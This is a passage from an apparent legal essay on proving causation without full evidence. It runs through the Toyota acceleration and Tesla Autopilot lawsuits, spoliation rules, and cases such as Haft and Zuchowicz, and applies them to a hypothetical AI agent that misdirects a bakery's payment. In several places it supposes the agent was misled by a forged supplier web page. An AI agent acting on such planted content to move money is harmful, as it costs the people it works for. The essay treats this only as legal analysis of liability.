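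A record might also have reduced the loss. If the software firm had emailed the bakery's owner a notice of the changed account number, the owner might have called the supplier the next morning instead of hearing about the missing payment a week later. The bakery would then have to prove how much money the bank could still have recovered that morning.

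## Toyota and Tesla in court: proof without a known bug and proof from a recovered log

An approval gate records what a person saw and how they answered. American juries have decided software cases with less evidence, including cases that Toyota and Tesla lost. Toyota's engine computers kept no record of software failures, so claimants who blamed the software for a crash had to argue from what it was capable of doing. Tesla had a detailed record of a fatal crash in Florida, but for well over a year of the lawsuit it told the claimants that it had no such record.

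### How software might open a throttle

The throttle controls how much air enters a petrol engine. In older cars a cable connects it to the accelerator pedal. Toyota replaced the cable with sensors that measure the pedal's position, a computer that calculates how far the throttle should open, and a motor that opens it, so in principle a software fault could speed up a car while the driver was braking. Toyota attributed the complaints of sudden acceleration to loose floor mats, sticking pedals and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal.

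The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, asked NASA's engineers to examine Toyota's electronics. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could produce the large throttle openings drivers described. They cautioned that this did not clear the system, because no realistic amount of testing could prove something so complex free of faults. Beasley Allen, a law firm for the claimants, writes that Toyota withheld some of the software's source code from NASA and misdescribed the Camry's memory protection. If the claimants' side is right about this, NASA's result is weaker evidence for Toyota.

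The claimants' lawyers then hired the software engineer Michael Barr. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) recalls that a team of seven engineers began reviewing the source code, the instructions that Toyota's programmers had written, in January 2012. James Selna, the federal judge who handled many of the lawsuits, set out the experts' findings in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing* (Selna, 2013).

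The 2005 Camry's program ran as a set of tasks. One large task, called Task X in the court papers, calculated the throttle angle, checked for failures and started the car's fail-safe modes. If a bug or an electrical disturbance corrupted the computer's memory, Task X could stop running, which the experts called "task death". The throttle would then freeze at its last angle, and Task X's failure checks would stop too. According to Barr, the fail-safe would then start only if the driver took her foot off the brake for about a fifth of a second. A wide-open throttle also reduces the vacuum that assists the brakes, and pumping the pedal can use up the rest, so a driver could brake and still fail to stop.

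### The Bookout verdict

In September 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Camry when the car sped down the off-ramp and crashed. She was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, was killed. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Her lawyers argued that a 150-foot skid mark proved she had been braking. According to *Embedded Expert* (2013), a press report on the trial, Barr told the court that a software malfunction had caused the crash and that Bookout had not confused the pedals.

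The jury agreed that electronic defects had made the car accelerate and awarded $3 million in compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). It also found that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others, which allowed it to add punitive damages, a further sum meant to punish the defendant. Toyota settled before the jury could set that sum. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety consultancy, reports that a dozen jurors stayed to discuss the case with the judge and the claimants' lawyers. One of the lawyers left convinced that the jury had been ready to punish Toyota.

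Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can tell how much weight this one gave the skid mark compared with the software testimony. In a ruling from the same month, Selna explained how a claim can survive when no expert can identify the fault.

### A trial without an identified fault

Ida Starr St. John stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school in April 2009. She later testified that when she lifted her foot from the brake, the car "just went wild" and sped up no matter how she braked. It hit a sign, a tree and then a brick column at the school gymnasium. She died in 2012, and her estate continued the lawsuit under Georgia law.

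The estate had a harder technical case than Bookout. Bookout's car was already moving fast, so a frozen throttle could explain why it did not slow down. St. John's car was standing still with its throttle almost closed, and a frozen throttle would have stayed almost closed. Selna therefore did not let Barr tell the jury that the death of Task X had caused this crash.

The estate's experts had found one relevant bug. Under certain conditions, it would reset the target throttle angle from about 6.5 degrees, the idle position, to 84 degrees. One of the experts conceded that this theory could have been tested, but nobody had tested it, so Selna excluded all evidence of the bug. He did not require tests for faults that were too complex or irregular to test. One expert had counted more than 16 million possible combinations of dead tasks.

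Selna also barred the experts from telling the jury that software had caused the crash. But he let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial. He reasoned that a jury could infer the cause from three kinds of evidence together.

Part of the evidence was technical. The experts could explain how memory corruption makes this software behave unpredictably. They could also testify that the signals from both pedal sensors passed through one converter, so if the converter failed, both signals could be wrong and still agree. This evidence could show that the car had a defect capable of opening the throttle.

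Other evidence suggested that St. John had been trying to stop. She had said so under oath, and witnesses at the scene heard her repeat that the car would not stop. Another witness saw her steer around a parked car at the end of a line of waiting parents, which suggests that she was at least reacting to what was in front of her.

The remaining step was to make other causes less likely. Toyota's main alternative explanation was that St. John had pressed the accelerator, and an occupational therapist testifying for Toyota described factors that put her at greater risk of a crash. Selna left this dispute to the jury. If the jurors believed that she had not pressed the accelerator, that would rule out Toyota's explanation, and something in the car must have malfunctioned.

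The estate did not have to identify the specific defect, because Georgia courts had long let claimants rely on circumstantial evidence when they were not to blame for the lack of direct evidence. In one case, a tyre burst and destroyed the part that might have shown the defect. In another, a maintenance worker threw away a fire extinguisher that had exploded. Both cases concerned manufacturing defects, but Selna predicted that Georgia's highest court would apply the same reasoning to the Camry's design and would not require the estate "to trace the untraceable". Selna wrote that if the Camry's software had recorded its own failures, an empty record would have supported Toyota. Because it did not record them, the lack of evidence of a particular failure was "merely inconclusive".

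Other federal judges applying Georgia law had been stricter. In a 2012 case about a fire in a parked Ford, the court dismissed the claim because the claimants' expert would not say that a defect had probably caused the fire. Selna acknowledged that this decision would have ended the St. John case if he had been bound to follow it. He ruled only that a reasonable jury could find for the estate, not that software had caused the crash.

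It also did not decide whether carelessness had caused the crash. Selna dismissed the negligence claim because Georgia does not allow a separate claim for negligent design. The design claim still involved a similar judgment, because Georgia's test is whether the maker chose the design reasonably, given its risks, its usefulness and the safer alternatives. The estate's experts proposed two alternatives: a brake signal that would directly override the throttle and an extra pump to maintain the brakes' vacuum.

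### "Capable of causing" is not "caused"

Toyota's central objection was that the experts had shown only what the software could do. Philip Koopman, one of the estate's experts, had said that a safety engineer should assume that a "single point of failure", such as the shared converter, can produce any behaviour. That assumption is sound for designing a car, because the engineer wants to prevent failures that nobody has yet seen, but it is not evidence that a particular car failed in that way.

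Selna accepted much of this objection. He wrote that the experts had not bridged the gap between "mere possibility and a reasonable certainty of cause", so he barred their opinions on causation. But he allowed Koopman's testimony because it was relevant to whether Toyota had chosen a reasonable design. The estate had to rely on St. John's account and the other evidence from the scene to connect that design to the crash.

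The strength of such evidence depends on whether it would look different if the driver had made a mistake. Someone who presses the wrong pedal usually believes it is the brake. Suppose that, in crashes like this, pedal errors outnumber software failures by 20 to 1. If drivers in both groups nearly always say they were braking, their testimony leaves the odds at about 20 to 1. A long skid mark is much more informative. If it is 40 times as likely after a software failure as after a pedal error, finding one changes the odds to 2 to 1 in favor of software failure, a probability of 67%.

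Those numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests that Bookout had the stronger case on causation. The skid mark was still not conclusive, since a driver can press the wrong pedal first and brake afterwards. A witness in St. John's case also remembered tyre marks, but one of the estate's experts conceded that the marks did not settle whether she had control of the car.

The ratio of pedal errors to software failures is disputed. NHTSA had repeatedly concluded that drivers and mechanical problems were the most likely causes of sudden acceleration. The estate produced an internal Toyota email about a search of customer complaints for "unintentional acceleration" that had returned about 60,000 results. This number is weaker evidence of a common defect than it appears, because the email's writer thought most of the complaints probably concerned a different problem.

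A jury could also believe St. John that the car malfunctioned and still not know whether the cause was badly designed software or corrosion in the throttle, which other experts for the estate blamed. This mattered less than it might have, because Toyota was answerable for the car in either case.

### The crash at Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a set of features that steer the car and control its speed while the driver supervises. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured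 him.

McGee never denied fault, telling the police, "I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign." The basic facts were largely undisputed by the time the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and that he was responsible for driving safely. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which suspend Autopilot after repeated signs of inattention. He had often cleared a strikeout by stopping, shifting into Park and setting off again. He had already received one on the day of the crash.

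Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design and failure to warn. They argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, monitored drivers better, and made the car warn McGee or brake. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on a two-lane county road.

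### The data Tesla said it did not have

After a crash, a Tesla normally packs its recent camera footage, sensor readings and computer data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn a snapshot into a video that shows what the car detected and how it responded. The claimants began asking for the data and the video in May 2023. Tesla produced some footage and logs but said it had never received a complete snapshot from McGee's car.

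In the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom described how the claimants disproved this. The Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers since 2019. The claimants obtained them in August 2024, and both sides inspected them that October. The claimants' experts then recovered the entire snapshot and evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

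Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts, reports that the car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. Deleting a file usually removes the computer's reference to it and leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them. The experts copied the memory chip bit by bit and found the file's name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents and used to check whether two copies match.

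Tesla said that it had searched two indexes for the car's identifiers, found nothing and concluded that the car had sent no snapshot. The claimants alleged that somebody had tried to delete the file and that Tesla had steered a police investigator away from requesting it. Bloom described Tesla's failure as negligent. She found too little evidence of a deliberate attempt to withhold or destroy data, so she did not go as far as Electrek, which accused Tesla of lying in its headline. She refused to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat the defect as proved, but Tesla had to pay the claimants' costs of recovering and analysing the data, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

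In a different lawsuit, a Florida state judge ruled in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two orders to hand over documents, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla had finally produced 123,000 pages of test reports and related material that July. A later Electrek article attributes what appears to be the same finding to the judge in the Benavides case.

### What the recovered data proved

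The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact and displayed a visual alert, but recorded no reason. Electrek reports that the car's map data marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone", although Autosteer kept working there.

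The recovered log is far better evidence than any Camry driver had. It shows that the sensors detected the Tahoe, and it supports the argument that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot by location. It does not show what would have happened if Tesla had done so. The claimants' experts agreed that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. One of them, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. Drivers without Autopilot also run the stop sign at that junction.

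The claimants had opposing evidence. McGee believed that the car would brake for a parked vehicle, which could explain why he felt able to look for his phone. Cummings thought that a remedy from a later Tesla recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because it would have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. His 23 strikeouts make that plausible. But the log could not show how McGee would have driven after a suspension, so the jury had to judge that from his habits and beliefs.

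### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

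In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the evidence about the snapshot had prejudiced the jury. It said that how a company handles data after a crash cannot show that the car was defective beforehand. Bloom had ruled during the trial that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the claimants argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Tesla quoted Cummings as telling the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Cummings was not on the jury, but Tesla's concern is reasonable, because jurors who think a company hid a file may punish it for that, whatever the file shows about the crash.

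Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July those states' attorneys general asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, also filed briefs supporting Tesla. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

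### When a party loses or destroys records

Spoliation is the destruction, alteration or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. The duty usually begins when the party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. From then on, a company must suspend any routine deletion of relevant records.

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronic records. It applies only if a party should have preserved the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and the information can't be restored or replaced from another source. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order only what is necessary to cure that harm. The judge may impose three harsher sanctions only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information: presuming that the lost record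 was unfavourable to that party, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, or deciding the whole case against that party.

Suppose the bakery complains to its software firm on Monday, and on Tuesday the firm's nightly clean-up deletes the trace of the $8,000 payment. If nobody thought to switch off the clean-up, the judge might let the jury hear about the deletion or make the firm pay to reconstruct events from bank and email records. The judge would not tell the jury to presume that the trace would have helped the bakery, but could do so if an engineer had deleted it to keep it from the bakery's lawyers. If the clean-up had run before the firm had any reason to expect a claim, the bakery would have no remedy under Rule 37(e).

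Requiring intent protects companies from losing a case through an honest mistake, but it leaves the claimant with most of the uncertainty when a company carelessly deletes evidence. Some state courts are more willing to presume that carelessly lost evidence would have hurt the company that lost it.

Bloom decided the Tesla dispute under Rule 37(b) rather than Rule 37(e), because the snapshot still existed. Rule 37(b) punishes disobedience of a court's orders to disclose evidence, and it also reserves the harshest sanctions for wilful conduct or bad faith. She noted that the claimants had received everything three months before the trial. Luckily for them, a second copy had survived on a computer in police custody. A business that uses an AI agent could protect itself by keeping its own copy of each trace.

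Neither rule would have helped the Camry drivers, since Toyota could not destroy a record that its software had never made. Selna responded to the missing record by accepting circumstantial proof. After two people drowned in a motel pool, California's Supreme Court faced the separate question of whether a defendant can have a duty to create a record.

### What experts can read in an AI agent

Barr's team could read Toyota's software because people had written it as explicit instructions. Reviewers can follow such code from a condition to its result, as the experts did when they found the bug that reset the throttle to 84 degrees. They can also see which safeguards are missing, which parts depend on a single component, and what the program fails to record. These findings can support a claim of careless design even if the reviewers never learn what happened on the day of the crash.

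A neural network, the kind of program inside a language model, has no comparable instructions. Training produces billions of numbers that together determine the model's behaviour. An expert therefore cannot find a line in the bakery's model instructing it to trust the supplier's website, or show that a competent programmer would have written a different one. Researchers can so far trace only some of a model's internal computation, so experts must rely mainly on repeated tests of its behaviour.

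But an AI agent also contains ordinary code, written by programmers, that gives the model its tools, checks its permissions, carries out its payments and stores its trace. An expert could read the accounting firm's code and show that nothing in it stops a payment to an account that the agent changed two minutes earlier. In the PocketOS case, a review of Railway's code could have confirmed that a deletion request took effect immediately. Such findings are closer to the Toyota experts' evidence than anything an expert could extract from the model.

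The inference Selna accepted would work less well for the model's own mistakes. Any language model can pay the wrong account, so that ability is weak evidence of what caused one particular payment. "Malfunction" is also harder to define. A car that accelerates by itself has plainly failed, but an agent that follows a convincing forged web page may be working much as its developer expected. And Toyota was responsible for the whole car, whereas the bakery might prove that something went wrong inside an agent and still not know whether to blame the model's developer, the software firm or the supplier of the payment tool.

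The bakery may have one advantage over the Camry drivers, because a good trace may let an expert replay the payment. But Selna excluded testimony about the one specific bug in the St. John case because the experts could have tested it and had not. A judge who followed the same reasoning might exclude an expert who attributes the payment to a passage on a web page without rerunning the agent with that passage removed.

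## Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel: when carelessness is the reason the cause is unknown

St. John's estate had her sworn account and several witnesses to make up for what Toyota's software had not recorded. The claimants in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1970, had far less evidence, because nobody saw the deaths they were suing over. One morning in June 1961, Morris Haft and his five-year-old son Mark went swimming at their motel in Palm Springs. Another guest noticed them playing in the shallow end, the father lying on two rubber rafts with the boy astride his stomach. The guest later saw from his room that they had moved towards the deep end. More than half an hour after that, he went back to the pool and found them both underwater.

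Haft's widow and daughter sued. California law required a lifeguard at a pool like this one, or a sign warning that there was none. The motel had neither. It also had no depth markings, no rescue pole and no emergency telephone numbers on display. These violations made the motel negligent as a matter of law, but the family still had to prove that the negligence caused the deaths, and the jury decided for the motel.

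### The lifeguard as a witness

The motel argued that a sign would have made no difference, because two people alone at a pool can see that there is no lifeguard. The law allowed the motel to put up a sign instead of hiring a lifeguard, so this argument would have defeated the claim. The court rejected it, holding that an owner who provided neither a sign nor a lifeguard must answer for the missing lifeguard. Otherwise any owner could say that the swimmer would have ignored a sign, and a dead swimmer's family could rarely prove the opposite.

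An AI company could try the same argument. If careful firms either install an approval gate or warn customers to check every payment, a firm that did neither might argue that the bakery would have ignored a warning. In *Haft*, the wording of a statute helped the court decide which precaution to imagine the defendant had taken. Without a statute, a court has more freedom to choose that precaution, and its choice can decide the case.

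The court held that the family had done enough to shift the burden of proof to the motel, which then had to show that a lifeguard would not have saved the Hafts. The family had proved negligence, and the facts strongly suggested that a competent lifeguard would have prevented the deaths. The pool was small and nobody else was using it, so an attentive lifeguard would have noticed two people in trouble. The court thought this evidence came very close to proving causation even without shifting the burden.

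The court also reasoned that the family lacked better evidence because the motel had not provided a lifeguard. A lifeguard's main job is to protect swimmers, but a lifeguard also witnesses what happens to them. If the court had demanded more proof from the family, the motel would have gained from "the lack of proof inherent in the lifeguardless situation". The court therefore required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard did not cause the deaths, perhaps with medical evidence that no rescuer could have saved the Hafts.

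Under this rule, a careless owner may pay for a death it did not cause. The court preferred that risk to leaving an innocent family with nothing. It added that all the motel's guests had benefited from the money saved on a lifeguard, and that the motel could spread the cost of the deaths among them through its prices.

The court ordered a new trial because nobody at the first one had known that the motel would have the burden of proof. The motel could still argue that Haft's own carelessness barred the claim for his death, but it could not make that argument about Mark, who had only followed his father into the water.

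### The apartment complex with broken gates

The same court, the Supreme Court of California, refused to shift the burden three decades later in *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001). Marianne Saelzler was delivering a package for Federal Express to a 300-unit apartment complex in Bellflower, near Los Angeles, one afternoon in 1996. She saw two young men outside a propped-open security gate and another inside. The three men beat her and tried to rape her, and the police never caught them.

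The owners had plenty of warning. In the previous year they had received 45 reports of broken gates or fences and 41 of trespassing, and the police had come about 50 times. Security staff escorted the complex's manager to her car. Guards patrolled at night, but the owners had not followed police advice to hire daytime guards. For the appeal, the owners did not contest that they had been careless.

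Saelzler nevertheless lost, by four votes to three, without a trial. The majority reasoned that her attackers might have been tenants entitled to pass through a working gate, since a gang reportedly had its headquarters in one of the buildings. It also reasoned that a patrolling guard might have been elsewhere among the 28 buildings. A security expert had testified that daytime guards and working gates would have prevented the attack, but the majority dismissed this as speculation because the expert knew no more about the attackers than anyone else did.

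A lower court had shifted the burden of proof to the owners because their failure was so flagrant. The majority held that even a flagrant failure does not relieve the claimant of proving causation. An eyewitness, a security camera, fingerprints or signs of a break-in might have supplied that proof.

The dissenting judges thought a jury should have decided. Justice Kennard argued that most criminals avoid guards, so a jury could reasonably infer that guards would probably have deterred these criminals. Both dissents quoted the legal scholar William Prosser, who observed that nobody can be certain a lifeguard would have saved a drowned child, but experience shows that lifeguards commonly save drowning children. Davies also criticises the majority in *Undercutting Premises Liability* for eroding the balance between judge and jury.

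The two cases differ in how likely the precaution was to work and in whether its absence explains the missing evidence. They don't differ in the degree of carelessness, since the apartment owners had at least as much warning as the motel. A lifeguard beside a small pool would almost certainly have seen the Hafts struggling and could probably have reached them. A guard in a large complex might never have met Saelzler's attackers. Nobody could identify the attackers because they escaped, and they might have escaped even with guards on duty.

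This is a difference of degree, because a guard who came upon the attack would also have been a witness. The dissent is persuasive about the patrols but less so about the gates, which would not have kept out tenants. The *Haft* rule has survived, and a headnote published by Recreation Law restates it in a later case. There, a marathon organiser had promised runners adequate drinks and afterwards admitted that it had not provided them.

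### Two hunters and an unconscious patient

In *Haft*, the Supreme Court of California relied on two of its own earlier decisions, in which the claimant could not tell which of several people had caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men. Both were 75 yards from him when they fired at a bird in his direction. A pellet hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell which of the two guns it came from. If each hunter had a 50% chance of having fired the pellet, neither was more likely than not to have done so, and both would have escaped liability.

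In *Summers*, the court held that each hunter had to clear himself if he could. Neither did, so both were liable for the whole injury. The court in *Haft* thought the case for shifting the burden was stronger there in one respect. The hunters were careless in firing towards Summers, but it was a coincidence that they fired together. A motel without a lifeguard can foresee that nobody may be watching when somebody drowns.

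In *Summers*, both hunters had been careless, and one of them had certainly fired the pellet. The rule depends on both facts. If the pellet had been equally likely to have come from an unknown third hunter, the court would have had much less reason to make the two defendants pay.

Joseph Ybarra could not even show what had injured him. He woke from an appendix operation in 1939 with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, and the muscles around it later wasted away. In the Supreme Court of California's *Ybarra v. Spangard*, decided in 1944, he relied on res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". This doctrine lets a court infer negligence from the accident. It has three conditions:

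- the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen unless somebody is negligent;
- something under the defendant's exclusive control caused it;
- the claimant did not bring it about.

The doctors and nurses objected that Ybarra had not shown which of them controlled whatever had hurt him. The court replied that they had made him unconscious and could not reasonably insist that he name the person responsible. It required an explanation from everyone who had control over his body or the instruments. At a second trial the judge found against all of them, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949).

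The first *Ybarra* opinion left open how far its reasoning extended beyond unconscious patients. A user of an AI agent is less helpless than such a patient because the user chose to start the agent. The doctrine may still apply, because a later Supreme Court of California opinion quotes Prosser's view that the claimant need not have been completely inactive. The evidence only has to remove the inference that the claimant was responsible.

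### The overdose

Ybarra had difficulty proving who had been careless, but in the Second Circuit's *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the government admitted carelessness. A naval hospital's pharmacy had told Patricia Zuchowicz to take 1,600 milligrams a day of the drug Danocrine, twice the recommended maximum. She took this dose for a month and the recommended maximum for about two more months. Less than a year after the prescription, doctors diagnosed her with primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and fatal lung disease, and she died of it in 1991. The trial judge awarded her husband just over $1 million.

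Nobody had previously linked Danocrine to this disease, and too few people had taken such a high dose for statistics to exist. A lung specialist ruled out the other drugs known to cause the disease and testified that the timing fitted, since Zuchowicz had been healthy before the overdose and developed symptoms soon after. The appeal court accepted this as enough to show that Danocrine had probably caused the disease.

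The evidence did not show that the overdose caused the harm, because the permitted dose might have caused it too. The bakery faces the same problem, because proof that the agent's error caused the harm would not prove that the missing approval gate did. Judge Calabresi, who wrote the opinion, compared the problem to a crash involving a speeding car. The car plainly contributed to the crash, and speed limits exist to prevent such crashes, but the same crash might have happened at a lawful speed.

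Casebriefs' *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a summary for law students, sets out the rule the court used to fill the gap in the evidence. If an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a judge or jury may find that the negligence caused it. When the link is strong, the defendant must bring evidence that the accident would have happened anyway. The government had not done so, and the court upheld the award.

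Abraham (2013) calls such cases "self-proving causation". Nearly every precaution exists to reduce some risk, so a loose reading of the rule would treat any breach followed by the expected harm as proof of causation. Saelzler would then have been entitled to a trial, because people hire guards to prevent attacks. Courts therefore have to decide which links between breach and harm are strong enough, and Abraham warns that they often have only intuition to guide them. *Zuchowicz* applied Connecticut law and did not bind California's courts. It also permitted, but did not require, the finding of causation that the trial judge had already made.

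### Unmeasured noise and untraceable fibres

English judges have usually responded to missing evidence more cautiously. Thomas Keefe worked as a ship's cook for more than 35 years, many of them on the Isle of Man Steam Packet Company's ferries. A test in 2004 showed that noise had damaged his hearing. He died before his claim came to court. His widow lost at trial but won £3,180 on appeal in 2010, as Manx Radio's *Steam Packet loses compensation battle* reports.

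The company had failed in its duty to measure the noise in its galleys. According to *Lost in Time* (2019), by Keoghs, a law firm that acts for defendants, an employer that fails in such a duty will find it harder to deny that the noise was excessive, and the court should treat the claimant's evidence "benevolently". The claimant still has the burden of proof but needs less evidence to meet it.

A missing record is not enough on its own for *Keefe* to apply. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa Manufacturing (GB) Ltd*, another hearing-loss case, the employer produced no noise surveys, but the trial judge would not infer that it had never carried any out. According to the law firm DWF (2019), an engineer had used readings from similar workplaces to conclude that the worker's average exposure had probably stayed below 90 decibels. The High Court reversed the trial judge's decision, but the Court of Appeal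 restored it in 2019. A customer who relies on *Keefe* against an AI company would therefore need to prove that the company carelessly failed to keep a log. If the company had kept one and properly deleted it years later, *Keefe* would be little help.

The House of Lords went much further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma after successive employers carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not determine which employer's fibres had started the cancer, so under the but-for test every employer would have escaped liability. The court held that a worker need only prove that an employer had materially increased the risk. The *Sienkiewicz* claim succeeded under this special rule.

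The uncertainty in *Fairchild* came from the limits of medicine, not from anyone's failure to keep a record that would have settled the matter. That helps explain why English courts have confined the *Fairchild* rule mainly to mesothelioma and close parallels. The rule does not help a claimant merely because there are many possible causes. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost most of his sight after doctors carelessly gave him too much oxygen. Excess oxygen was one of five possible causes, and the House of Lords refused to presume that it was the actual one.

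### Lost evidence as a separate harm

The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein offer a more general theory in *Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001). They argue that someone who wrongfully deprives a claimant of the means to prove a case causes a separate harm, which they call evidential damage. A court could respond by making the defendant disprove the claim, or by awarding compensation for the lost chance of proving it. At the Lone Palm, the evidential damage was the lack of a witness to the drownings.

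The theory also covers records that a defendant carelessly failed to make, which the rules about destroyed evidence do not. It gives companies a reason to keep records that might be used against them. But people ordinarily have no duty to collect evidence for a future opponent, so a court must first find a reason why this defendant had one. The compensation is also hard to calculate, because nobody knows what the missing evidence would have shown. Israeli courts have used the idea, especially where hospitals failed to keep proper medical records, but American and English courts have not adopted it as a general rule.

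### An agent with no log and no gate

Suppose the accounting-software firm gave the bakery's agent no approval gate and kept no log. The bakery knows that its $8,000 went to the wrong account and little else. It persuades the court that a careful firm would have provided both. However, good studies of similar businesses indicate that after a change of bank details 10% of payments go astray without a gate, and 7% with one. The probability that the missing gate caused the loss is:

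(10 − 7) ÷ 10 = 30%

Under the ordinary rule, the bakery loses. The other rules would help it to different extents:

| Rule | What the bakery could gain | Where the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| *Haft* | The firm must prove that a gate would have made no difference | The facts must first strongly suggest that a gate would have worked, and 30% is too low |
| *Summers* | Each of two careless companies must clear itself | One of them must have caused the loss, but it may have been a fraudster's work or an error that no reasonable care would have prevented |
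| Res ipsa loquitur | The court may infer that somebody was careless | Well-built agents also make mistakes, and the bakery has already proved carelessness |
| *Zuchowicz* | The court may infer that the missing gate caused the loss | The firm can answer with the 30% figure |
| *Keefe* | The court treats the bakery's evidence generously | Generosity about what happened does not show how a bookkeeper would have answered the prompt |
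| *Fairchild* | An increase in risk from 7% to 10% could be enough | Courts have not extended the rule to ordinary financial losses |
| Evidential damage | The court compensates the bakery for its lost proof, or shifts the burden | Few courts accept the theory |

Even if a court shifted the burden, the bakery might still lose. The firm could offer the same studies, which give a 70% chance that a gate would have made no difference. A shifted burden decides a case when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, but it does not outweigh good evidence for the defendant. The bakery should therefore ask whether the 7% figure fits its own payment, which a firm that logged nothing may struggle to prove.

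The missing gate resembles the missing lifeguard, because a gate might have stopped the payment and would also have recorded what the bookkeeper saw. A log would only have recorded events. Its absence did not cause the money to go to the wrong account, so the bakery's only complaint about the log is the loss of evidence.

That evidence could have been valuable. Suppose that in five of every ten misdirected payments, the web page the agent read named a stranger as the account holder, and a bookkeeper at a gate would have stopped three of those five. In the other five, the page showed nothing wrong and a gate would have stopped none, so a gate would have stopped three in ten overall. A log with a copy of the page would show which group the bakery's payment belonged to. If it belonged to the first, the probability of causation would be 60%, and the bakery would win.

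The missing log has deprived the bakery of an even chance of winning. Under Porat and Stein's theory, a court might value that chance at half of the $8,000, or $4,000. If the bookkeeper remembers seeing a stranger's name on the supplier's page that day, a court following *Keefe* could instead judge that testimony generously, because the firm kept no copy of the page to contradict it. Legislatures can also create presumptions of causation, as the European Union has done for some product claims.

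### Does an opaque model defeat the legal tests?

The judges in these cases dealt with gaps in ordinary evidence. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that modern AI creates a deeper problem. Legal tests of intent and causation depend on evidence of human behaviour, which lawyers can gather by questioning people and reading their emails. A neural network spreads its decision-making across thousands of artificial neurons and may use patterns that no human can perceive, so even its creators may be unable to explain why it acted or predict what it will do. Bathaee concluded that a court can then infer little about the intent or conduct of the people who built or deployed it.

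Bathaee rejected the common remedy of requiring transparency, which would burden new companies and might amount to a ban on systems that nobody can make transparent. Bathaee also rejected strict liability, another common remedy, which would not work as intended because people cannot take precautions against effects they cannot foresee. Bathaee instead proposed a sliding scale. Existing tests would mostly still work when AI only assists a human decision. When AI acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what constraints people placed on it and how vigilantly they monitored it.

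The retired American judge Brian MacKenzie (2025), in *AI Tort Liability*, replies that negligence law already handles complicated causes, such as chemical exposures and drug side effects. It requires evidence that the breach probably caused the harm, and a court can look for that evidence in "human failures" without decoding every computational step. *Zuchowicz* supports this view. The trial judge accepted a theory of how the overdose damaged the patient's blood vessels, but the appeal court thought the specialist's evidence about timing and other causes was enough to link the drug to the disease.

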